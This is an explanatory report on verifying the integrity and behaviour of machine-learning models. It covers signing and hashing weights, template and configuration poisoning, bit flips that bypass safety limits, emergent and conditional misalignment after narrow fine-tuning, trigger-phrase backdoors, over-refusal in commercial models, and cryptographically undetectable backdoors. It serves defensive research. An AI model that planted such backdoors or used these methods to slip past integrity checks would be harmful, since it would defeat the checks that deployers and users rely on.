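Random sampling is as weak here as it is for training data. If an attacker alters 100 of the roughly 27 million blocks in a 7-billion-weight model, a verifier has to rebuild about 800,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

An attacker can prepare a model's original weights so that they become harmful when quantised. Even rebuilding the quantised file exactly doesn't expose this attack, because an honest rebuild produces the same harmful file.

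Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantises a model sign a list of everything they used, including the recipe, the build environment and the hash of the calibration file. Independent rebuilders could then publish their results in an append-only log, giving users roughly the assurance that reproducible builds give Debian users. The effect on performance would be negligible. Rounding after each operation raised one model's perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within measurement error. A proposal to make this llama.cpp's default was still open in September 2026.

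### Templates and settings outside the signature

An attacker can also change a model's answers without altering the weights, by modifying the template that puts the user's question into the format the model expects, the configuration files that set options, or any script that edits the answer before the user sees it. Some publishers sign only the weights, so their signatures don't cover these files.

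Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested an attack that uses two such files together. The attacker takes a legitimate model, hides a marker and extra code in its script, puts matching hashes in a configuration file, and uploads the altered bundle to a public site. When the script runs, it compares the marker and its own text with the hashes. If both match, it changes the model's answer after it has been generated. The attack splits the condition between two files so that a scanner that examines each one separately is less likely to notice it.

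Arif and colleagues ran the attack on 15 language and vision-language models, using harmless changes such as an inserted banner. On the five models in the main comparison, the change took effect in 91% to 100% of cases. When a signature covered the weights but not the script or configuration file, the rate was still 75% to 82%. It is not obvious why signing only the weights would lower the rate, since the altered files go unchecked. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to how the tests displayed, parsed or filtered the answers, so the drop is poor evidence that partial signing helps.

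Signing and verifying the whole bundle prevents the attack, because any edit to the script or configuration file changes its hash. Arif and colleagues say this holds "by construction", so the claim is a logical argument rather than a measured success rate. The protection also requires the user to insist on the original developer's signature. Otherwise the attacker could sign the altered bundle under another name, and every hash would match.

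The demonstration needed a secret key on the machine that ran the script, which might be hard for an outside attacker to arrange. But the key only kept other people from activating the hidden code, and a simpler attack could omit it. Liu and Tsai cite work by Fogel and colleagues, who put a backdoor in a chat template without changing the weights.

The OpenSSF format can already cover all of these files with one signature, but publishers still have to include every file that affects the answers, and users have to check all of them. Arif and colleagues also propose a small program that compares the running script with a trusted hash and blocks it if they differ. Like Tripwire, this program needs a clean reference copy.

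### Refusing to load a changed file

Whoever runs a model can check its files as it starts. KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes, often downloads the weights from online storage when it starts another copy of a model, but does not verify them. Kliukovkin measured how much time a hash check would add.

The time that hashing adds to a download depends on when the computer calculates the hash. Downloading 140 GB of test data, about the size of a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight, took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash faster than the disk could write. Hashing it afterwards raised the total to 57 minutes, because the computer had to read everything from the disk again. For a 14 GB download, hashing afterwards added 7%.

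The test disk could handle only about 125 megabytes per second, so hashing might add more time on a system with faster storage. Kliukovkin did not time the signature check itself, but the time it takes does not grow with the size of the model.

Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe refuse to start a model whose hash or signature is wrong. It would also refuse if the signature were missing or the checking software crashed, because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise delete the signature. A milder setting would start the model and report the problem. Kliukovkin intends this setting only for organisations still introducing signatures, and warns that it does not guarantee integrity. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when the paper came out in July 2026.

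A check that refuses to load a changed file turns detection into prevention, as discarding mismatched images does for a dataset. The altered model never runs, so it leaves nothing to undo. But an attacker who can corrupt the stored file can stop the service from starting.

### Checking the model in memory

A check at startup leaves a gap between checking a file and using it. In Kliukovkin's design, other programs running alongside the model may be able to reach the storage that holds the verified files and alter them after the check. If the model crashes and restarts, it may reload the files without another check.

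Gan and Ghodsi narrow this gap by hashing the weights after they reach the GPU's memory. Ordinary hashing goes through a file from beginning to end, which doesn't suit a GPU. Their software divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and then combines the hashes as a transparency log does. It can also record a separate hash for each layer, so a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning changed only the intended layers.

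The GPU computed SHA-3, a newer hash function, up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor. For the more common SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for, the GPU was at most about 30 times as fast on the main test machine. Hashing the largest model, with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on the ordinary processor. The most efficient GPU version needed 54 megabytes of extra memory for this model, and signing the result took about 9 milliseconds.

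The software works only on NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. The time saved should matter more for larger models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes.

Faster hashing makes it practical to repeat the check while a model is in use. This could matter because an attacker may need to change very little. Liu and Tsai cite Coalson and colleagues, who bypassed language models' safety restrictions by flipping at most 25 bits in the weights. The next hash check would reveal such a change if it was still there, but the model might have given harmful answers in the meantime.

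All these checks assume that the checking software has not been tampered with, but an intruder who controls the machine could replace it with a program that always reports success. Confidential computing addresses this by running the software in a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor described earlier for training runs. The hardware can then sign a statement about which program ran and what it measured.

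Gan and Ghodsi note that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already support confidential computing, but they did not use it when running their own checks, so their timings exclude its overhead. Spoczynski and Melara describe a design that would combine GPU hashing with Intel's version of confidential computing. They say the hashing is possible on current hardware, but the attestation depends on a future extension that would securely connect the protected area to the GPU.

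Attestation would be most useful to customers who rent a model from a cloud provider and can't hash the weights themselves. It could show them that an approved program had loaded weights with a particular hash, but they would still have to know which hash to expect.

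## Why do training and test results say so little about later behaviour?

A customer who has verified a model's signature knows which file they are running but not how it will behave. The usual way to find out is to test it.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) explains why testing a model is harder than testing ordinary software. Developers train and test a model on individual cases. A programmer who tries a sorting routine on ten lists can also read the code that will handle every other list. A model has no such code, so someone who tries it on ten inputs learns how it handles those ten and needs a theory to predict how it will handle others.

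### What a clean test proves

Learning theory supplies one for a particular situation. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently and at random from the same distribution that the model will meet in use. If the model fails on a share p of such inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in the test is

(1 − p)^n.

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level, which is roughly p = 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

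This guarantee requires no knowledge of the model's design or training, and it holds even for a model with a backdoor. But at a billion uses a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 still allows 300,000 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

If the model fails some of the tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar limit. With probability at least 1 − δ,

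true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a model that failed 2% of the tests probably fails less than 3.2% of the time in use.

Both results require a fresh sample. If the developer adjusts the model after seeing its test score and then reports a new score on the same test, the inputs are no longer independent of the model.

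Training and test results also predict later behaviour only if the inputs in use come from the distribution that the tester sampled, and an attacker has no reason to keep to it. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user whenever a chosen phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", comes first. The model answers about 88% of questions correctly without the phrase, the same as before the poisoning, but nearly always repeats the user's mistake when the phrase is present.

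Suppose the tester knew that the trigger was two words from a list of 50,000. There are 2.5 billion such pairs, so 10,000 random guesses would have a 1 in 250,000 chance of including the right one. The attacker, who knows the phrase, can make the model fail almost every time. The limit of 3 in 10,000 still holds for the tester's distribution, but not for inputs that the attacker picks. An attacker can even use cryptography to design a trigger that no feasible amount of testing would find.

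### When the inputs in use are different

Inputs also change for innocent reasons, and theorists have tried to extend the guarantee to cover this. The best-known result comes from Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). Let S be the source distribution, from which the training and test inputs come, and T the target distribution, which the model meets in use. For any classifier h in a set of possible classifiers H,

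ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε_T(h) | The classifier's error rate in use |
| ε_S(h) | Its error rate on the source distribution, which an ordinary test estimates |
| ½ d(S, T) | A measure of how different the two distributions are, from 0 to 1. Take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree on S with how often they disagree on T. The term is the largest gap that any pair can produce |
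| λ | The lowest combined error on S and T that any single classifier in H can achieve |

For example, a hospital might test a classifier on scans from one machine and use it on scans from another. If the test error is 5%, the distance term is 10% and λ is 2%, the error on the new machine is at most 17%. The hospital can estimate the distance from unlabelled scans, but λ depends on the correct labels for the new scans, so people often have to assume it is small.

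Now let S be ordinary inputs and T be inputs that carry a trigger. Suppose H contains a clean classifier and a backdoored one that disagree on 0% of S and 100% of T. The distance term is then 1, so the bound allows any error rate up to 100%. λ may still be close to zero, because the clean classifier does well on both distributions. The bound therefore can't help a user find out which of the two classifiers they have.

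If only a share q of the inputs in use carry the trigger, the distance term is at most q, so a small q adds little to the bound. However, the bound limits only the average error. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a face recognition system that lets in anybody wearing a particular piece of jewellery. If one visitor in a million wears it, the attacker still gets into the building, but the average error hardly changes.

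A defender can't estimate the distance without samples of the triggered inputs, and a defender who had those samples could test the model on them directly.

### Why theory has not closed the gap

A theory of why neural networks do well on new inputs might also predict where they will do badly. Three older results explain why such a theory has been hard to find.

Traditional bounds depend on how many different patterns a type of model can fit. If it can fit almost anything, a good training score is weak evidence that it has learned something real. Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. When trained with the true labels, the same networks reached high accuracy on new images. A bound that considers only the type of network and the number of examples must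 hold in both cases, so it is too loose to be useful in the second.

Many later bounds took account of how training works but still relied on uniform convergence, which means showing that training error is close to true error for a whole set of models at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed cases in which this approach must fail, even when the set contains only the models that training usually produces. In one case, a network learns to tell apart points on two concentric spheres and labels new points almost perfectly. The researchers then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all the moved points wrong, although together they look just like another random sample. Any guarantee that holds for all typical models and all typical samples therefore has to allow for errors close to 100%.

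D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained copies of the same image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied much more on degraded pictures, such as pixelated ones. The team found similar problems in medical imaging and language models, and called them underspecification, because the training data and the test do not determine which of several different models the developer will get. The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* deliberately exploits the fact that different models can pass the same test.

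More recent bounds avoid some of these problems by measuring how far a model can be compressed. Only about 2^C models have a description C bits long. If C is small compared with the number of training examples, a good score on those examples is less likely to be luck, because there are few models that could have fit them by chance.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the Pythia language models, bounding their average loss in predicting the next token. In a typical case, the method guarantees a loss of no more than about 3.8, compared with a measured loss of about 2 and a loss of about 11 for random guessing. The corresponding perplexities are about 45, 7 and 50,000.

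The guarantee covers a quantised and slightly altered version of each model, and only its next-token predictions in contexts taken from the training text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that an earlier bound for Llama 2 applies to a version with 2-bit weights and may not hold for the original.

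Researchers call a bound "non-vacuous" if it beats random guessing, which is a low standard. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports such a bound for Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion weights. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 13.6 bits per token, against about 18 for random guessing. A model could meet it and still be as uncertain as someone choosing at random among 12,000 tokens.

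The strongest recent result concerns accuracy on whole tasks. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-weight model from the Qwen family on four sorts of problem with checkable answers: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's accuracy on new problems is no lower than

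measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m],

where m is the number of training problems, n the number of answers sampled for each, and C the compressed size, in bits, of the changes that training made to the weights.

With illustrative figures of m = 450,000, n = 64, δ = 0.05 and C = 5,000 bits, the formula subtracts 7 percentage points. An ordinary LoRA correction might have 10 million weights of 16 bits each, which makes C = 160 million bits. The formula then subtracts about 1,250 percentage points, so it gives no guarantee.

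Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a model with ordinary LoRA first, then taught a second model to imitate it while adjusting very few parameters. The second model kept 84% to 97% of the first one's performance. Its guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before training. A company could reasonably use such a guarantee to rule out that a model had merely memorised its practice problems.

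The guarantee applies only if the problems the model is given in use come from the same distribution as the training problems. Zhu and colleagues can extend the guarantee to a new distribution if they have labelled examples from that distribution, using much the same Hoeffding calculation as any other tester. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over problems, so a model could meet it comfortably and still insert a security flaw whenever a program mentions a particular company.

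The lack of theory is also one reason why Fang and colleagues could not offer a provably secure way to check training records.

### Narrow training that changed behaviour elsewhere

The theory allows for unexpected behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and language models have shown it in experiments, sometimes after training that looked very ordinary.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, the assistant wrote code with an unrequested security flaw and did not mention the flaw. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. Models trained on secure answers to the same tasks did not. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment", where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

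The best-known misalignment rate, about 20% of answers, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on secure or insecure code. They did this twice for each open model, with different random seeds. They asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentence openings, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and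 then shooting them.

GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models showed it with both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell by 3.1 and 4.4 points relative to the secure version, and the score of a Qwen model with 235 billion weights fell by 1.0 and 1.2. Three others showed the effect with only one seed. Larger models were more susceptible.

The misalignment also appeared late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task after 8 of the 40 steps, while its other behaviour was still normal. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping earlier could have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. This remedy is practical for a developer who tests for misalignment with questions that reveal it, but it would not restrain an attacker who wants the model to be misaligned.

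Other researchers doubt how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier studies had reported that a little further training could undo the misalignment, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that reported misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds, and that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

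These criticisms make emergent misalignment look less common and less uniform than the first results suggested, but no easier to predict. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment in which many checkpoints from a single pre-training run were fine-tuned on insecure code. The fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly over the course of the run. A developer who tests how a dataset affects one version of a model may therefore learn little about how it will affect the next.

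A leading explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during their initial training, and that narrow fine-tuning can bring out a bad one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that become stronger in misaligned models. Artificially strengthening single patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and suppressing the patterns brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text associated with the patterns, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. An inspector checking for poisoned data would have no reason to remove such stories. If this explanation is right, the bad behaviour comes partly from harmless fiction that the model was trained on long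 before it was trained on any insecure code.

### Backdoors that arise by generalisation

Someone who asks the right questions can see emergent misalignment, but it is harder to notice if it appears only in certain contexts. Betley and colleagues had already shown that an attacker could cause this deliberately. When they trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, its misalignment also appeared only after the trigger.

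In a later study, another team led by Betley produced a backdoor without showing the model any harmful answers. The training data contained 90 questions about personal details, with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Each question also asked for the answer in an unusual format. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on these questions and answers mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The trained model normally behaved well and said it was ChatGPT, but when a prompt asked for the unusual format, it took on Hitler's character and gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. As with subliminal learning, someone checking the examples one at a time would have found little to object to.

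In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that developers can create such backdoors by accident while trying to prevent misalignment. They tested three common remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. All three removed most or all of the misalignment in standard tests, but it returned when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

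In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were for other dishes and were safe. The model then answered general questions normally. It gave no misaligned answers when asked for advice about boredom on a road trip, but when the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The table compares this with their experiments on insecure code.

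| Model and training | Cue in the prompt | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | "Fishing trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, the rest ordinary chat | Request to format the answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Same request | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good examples | Same request | Near zero | 0.41% |
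| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Mention of preparing a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The researchers wrote prompts to bring out the behaviour, so the rates in the table don't show how often it occurs in normal use. Training on good data afterwards also worked quite well, leaving a rate of only 0.41%. But GPT-4o got almost the same clean result on standard tests whether insecure code made up 20% or 90% of its training data, so those tests could not show how much of a problem remained.

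The third remedy, rewording the prompts, produced the strangest triggers. Developers use a version called inoculation prompting, in which the training examples include an instruction that explains the bad behaviour, so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the models had given their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked for the special format, but with it, most models did so in no more than 1%. When the test prompt also included this instruction, the rate rose to almost 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought out the Hitler character in a substantial share of answers.

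*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports unexpected backdoors from inoculation prompting, though not in every experiment. The results vary widely between training runs, and Dubiński and colleagues got much cleaner behaviour with a different inoculating instruction. They still recommend the remedies, as long as developers don't treat a clean test result as proof that the misalignment has gone.

Commercial models show milder forms of the same problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for cases where a model uses a behaviour in the wrong context because of accidental patterns in its training data. Inappropriate refusals appeared in 100% of the search's results for GPT-5.1 and 1% of those for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the prompts were chosen to expose failures, these figures don't measure how often users encounter them.

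When a backdoor arises by generalisation, a search for breaches may have no tampering to find. The backdoor may also differ internally from one that an attacker planted directly. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) identifies patterns of activity shared by several conventional backdoors. In a model whose backdoor had arisen by generalisation, those patterns were weak, and intervening on them did not reliably stop the bad behaviour.

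### How much testing can predict

Companies deploy models after ordinary testing, and most of the time the models behave roughly as expected from the tests. Part of the reason is that most inputs in use resemble tested ones. Some regularities also hold across different kinds of input, although no theorem guarantees this.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. Let p_in be the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and p_out the rate on another subject. They found that

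Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. To take invented values, if α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs about 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the other rate would rise to about 62%.

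For each pair of subjects, one line fitted all five models well, whatever the learning rate or amount of data. It explained at least 90% of the variation in all 14 pairs in the main comparison, which included models trained to flatter users. In a fairer test, the researchers fitted the line without one model and used it to predict that model's results. It then explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery but 67% for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B clearly departed from the pattern in one pair, with a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

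The regularity also suggests a way to limit the spread. When Mukherjee and colleagues let training change only the last three layers, the slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when training changed only the first three. The model could still learn the behaviour on the training subject, but less of it carried over to home repairs.

Predictions are poorer when the behaviours themselves differ. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened one of 24 traits at a time in three models and measured the effect on the other traits. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the targeted trait. The best predictor of these side effects was the results of the same experiment on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 means a perfect ordering and 0 no relation). Claude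 Opus 5.5, which predicted the side effects from descriptions of the experiments without seeing the results, reached only about 0.35.

Some side effects were the opposite of what people might expect. Training the models to be more cooperative also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalisation is still hard to predict.

These studies support fair confidence in ordinary testing, especially when a developer has results from similar models and knows roughly what users will ask. Testing offers much less protection against an attacker. Mukherjee and colleagues can predict a model's behaviour on home repairs because they have measured other models on the same topic, but a developer can't do the same for inputs with a trigger that only the attacker knows.

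### Proving behaviour instead of testing it

For conventional programs, engineers have a stronger method than testing, called formal verification. They write a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and prove mathematically that the program meets it on every possible input. For a sorting program, the specification might require that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the same items as the input. The second requirement is necessary because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first.

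The best-known large example is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls which parts of a computer's memory other programs can use. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as a formal specification requires. A computer checked the proof, which was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of other code worked correctly.

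This does not contradict Cohen's proof that no program can recognise every virus. Cohen ruled out a single method that works for all programs, whereas the seL4 team proved facts about one program that they had designed with the proof in mind.

Researchers can prove facts about neural networks too, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. For example, a single artificial neuron might output max(0, 2x − y). Simple arithmetic shows that its output is between 0.5 and 1.1 for all of the infinitely many inputs with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3.

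Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives limits for a whole network, but they quickly become too loose. If one neuron outputs x and another outputs −x, their sum is always 0, but a method that treats them as independent can only show that it is between −0.2 and 0.2. Exact methods avoid this by considering separately the cases where each neuron is active or inactive. With 300 neurons there can be up to 2^300 combinations, so these methods need ways to rule out most of them at once.

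Katz and colleagues (2017) managed this for an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid collisions. Each of its networks had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. One property they checked was about a network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Experts could write down what the networks should do because there were so few inputs, all of them physical quantities.

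For image classifiers, researchers usually prove local robustness, meaning that the label stays the same if no pixel of a given picture changes by more than a small amount. Verification tools have become much more powerful since 2017. A 2022 competition included a classifier with 138 million weights, although some of its tasks allowed changes to only a single pixel. Each proof covers only one picture and small changes to it. It would not rule out the backdoor in *BadNets*, because a sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a large amount.

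Even with larger proofs, developers would still have to specify what to prove. Even "stop at stop signs" is not an adequate specification for a self-driving car. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the car should ignore signs printed on a shirt, attached to an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer. "Give honest and harmless answers" is even vaguer. A developer could prove that a model never outputs certain words, but an answer can be harmful without containing them.

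Researchers who measure misalignment get round this by using another language model to judge the answers. This works tolerably well for estimating rates. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 completions, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.60, which they describe as moderate agreement. The judge would be a poor specification, however, because a proof that it accepts every answer would also cover bad answers that it accepts by mistake, and the judge may have a backdoor of its own.

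Engineers can often write a precise specification for the conventional software around a model, even when they can't write one for the model itself. For example, they could prove that a payment program never sends more than $1,000 without a person's approval, whatever the model outputs. The proof would hold even if the model were backdoored, but it would not cover the quality of the model's advice to the person who approves the payments.

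## Can tampering with a model be made undetectable?

A defender who can neither specify good behaviour nor test for all of it might look for signs of tampering instead. They could compare the model with honestly trained ones, search its weights for odd structure, or train another model to recognise backdoors. Cohen's proof about viruses did not rule out detectors that are usually right. But for some backdoors, cryptographers have shown that any practical detector does hardly better than guessing at random.

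*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on new applications and finds it as accurate as promised. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The firm can sell this service to applicants. Could the bank have discovered the backdoor by inspecting the classifier?

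### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define the term by comparing two training procedures. The honest one returns a model, while the attacker's returns a model and a secret key. A detector receives one model and answers "tampered" or "clean". Its advantage is

|P("tampered" | the model is tampered) − P("tampered" | the model is honest)|.

A detector's advantage ranges from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a perfect detector. If half the models are tampered, a detector with an advantage of 0.12 can be right 56% of the time. The backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient detector shrinks towards zero as the models grow. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

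A backdoor is black-box undetectable if detectors that can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs cannot find it. It is white-box undetectable if even detectors that can read all the model's weights cannot find it.

The definition covers detectors that nobody has invented yet, so an attack that meets it ends the usual cycle in which each new detector prompts a new attack. It also implies that the tampered model is about as accurate as an untampered one, because otherwise an accuracy test would detect the tampering.

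Defenders may want to do several things besides detecting a backdoor, and a theorem about one task may not apply to another:

- **Detection:** deciding whether a model contains a backdoor.
- **Finding a trigger:** producing at least one input that activates it.
- **Reconstruction:** working out the general rule for which inputs activate it, so as to block triggers nobody has seen yet.
- **Removal:** making the triggers stop working, which may be possible without doing any of the others.

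### A backdoor that opens only to a signature

The holder of a secret key can digitally sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can use such signatures to plant a backdoor in any classifier. The tampered classifier behaves exactly like the original unless its input contains a valid signature, in which case the attacker decides the output.

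An efficient tester will get the same answers from both classifiers, because any input on which they disagree must contain a valid signature, which the tester cannot forge if the signature scheme is secure. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The two-word trigger in the previous section was one of 2.5 billion pairs, so a patient tester could try them all. Signatures are much harder to guess. At the usual 128-bit security level, a tester who tried a billion billion inputs would have about a 1 in 340 billion billion chance of finding a triggered one.

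Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find a trigger, because the classifier contains only the public key. But an inspector might find the part of the network that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. Because that part determines which inputs are triggers, the inspector could use it to block triggered inputs, but still couldn't produce one. A defender without the weights can do much less, and can't make a new triggered input even after recording many of them.

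Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves all its weights unchanged. The rewritten network gives the same answers, has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. But a developer would probably notice that training had no effect, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden might avoid this technique.

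### Tampering with the random numbers

White-box undetectability is harder to achieve because the detector can read everything. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for networks that use random Fourier features. These have one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. Training sets only the output weights w₁ to w_m. The label for an input x is the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

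where gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers.

The dishonest trainer uses the right data and algorithm but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. They look like ordinary random numbers unless someone examines them along one secret direction, where they have a regular pattern. An attacker who knows this direction can shift any input slightly along it and change the sign of every cosine, which changes the sign of the whole sum, whatever output weights the training produced.

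To prove that no efficient detector exists, Goldwasser and colleagues show that such a detector could also solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which asks whether random-looking points have such a hidden pattern. Bruna and colleagues had already shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the same kind of problem being hard, so an efficient detector for this backdoor would threaten that encryption.

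The theorem holds even if the detector sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would be valid without revealing the backdoor. The verifier also has to control where the random numbers come from, for instance by requiring a seed calculated from the data, as Choi and colleagues proposed.

The backdoor has practical weaknesses. The attacker activates it by adding the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and learn the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more serious problem. People without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the attacker's, which leaves the key of little use. The backdoored network also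 leaves random some weights that most networks would train, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive that training.

### Why robustness is hard to certify

Suppose a training algorithm produced perfectly robust classifiers, meaning that no small change to an input altered its label. An attacker with an undetectable backdoor for this algorithm could produce a classifier in which every input had a small change that altered its label, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this would apply to any robust training method invented later.

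An efficient program that certified honest classifiers as robust and rejected backdoored ones would be a detector, which the theorem rules out. An efficient program that never certifies a backdoored classifier must therefore reject nearly all the honest ones from the same algorithm.

The theorem is consistent with the robustness proofs described in the previous section. Verification tools can still succeed on particular networks and pictures, and the theorem does not cover exact methods, because they can take exponential time. But when an efficient tool fails to certify a network, a customer can't tell whether the network was tampered with or is just hard to verify.

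### When unlimited computing power does not help

These theorems assume that the detector has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues proved in July 2026 that some backdoors stay hidden even from detectors without this limit, a property called statistical undetectability. The networks must meet three conditions:

1. The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random matrix to produce m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The matrix entries follow the standard bell curve, and training never changes them.
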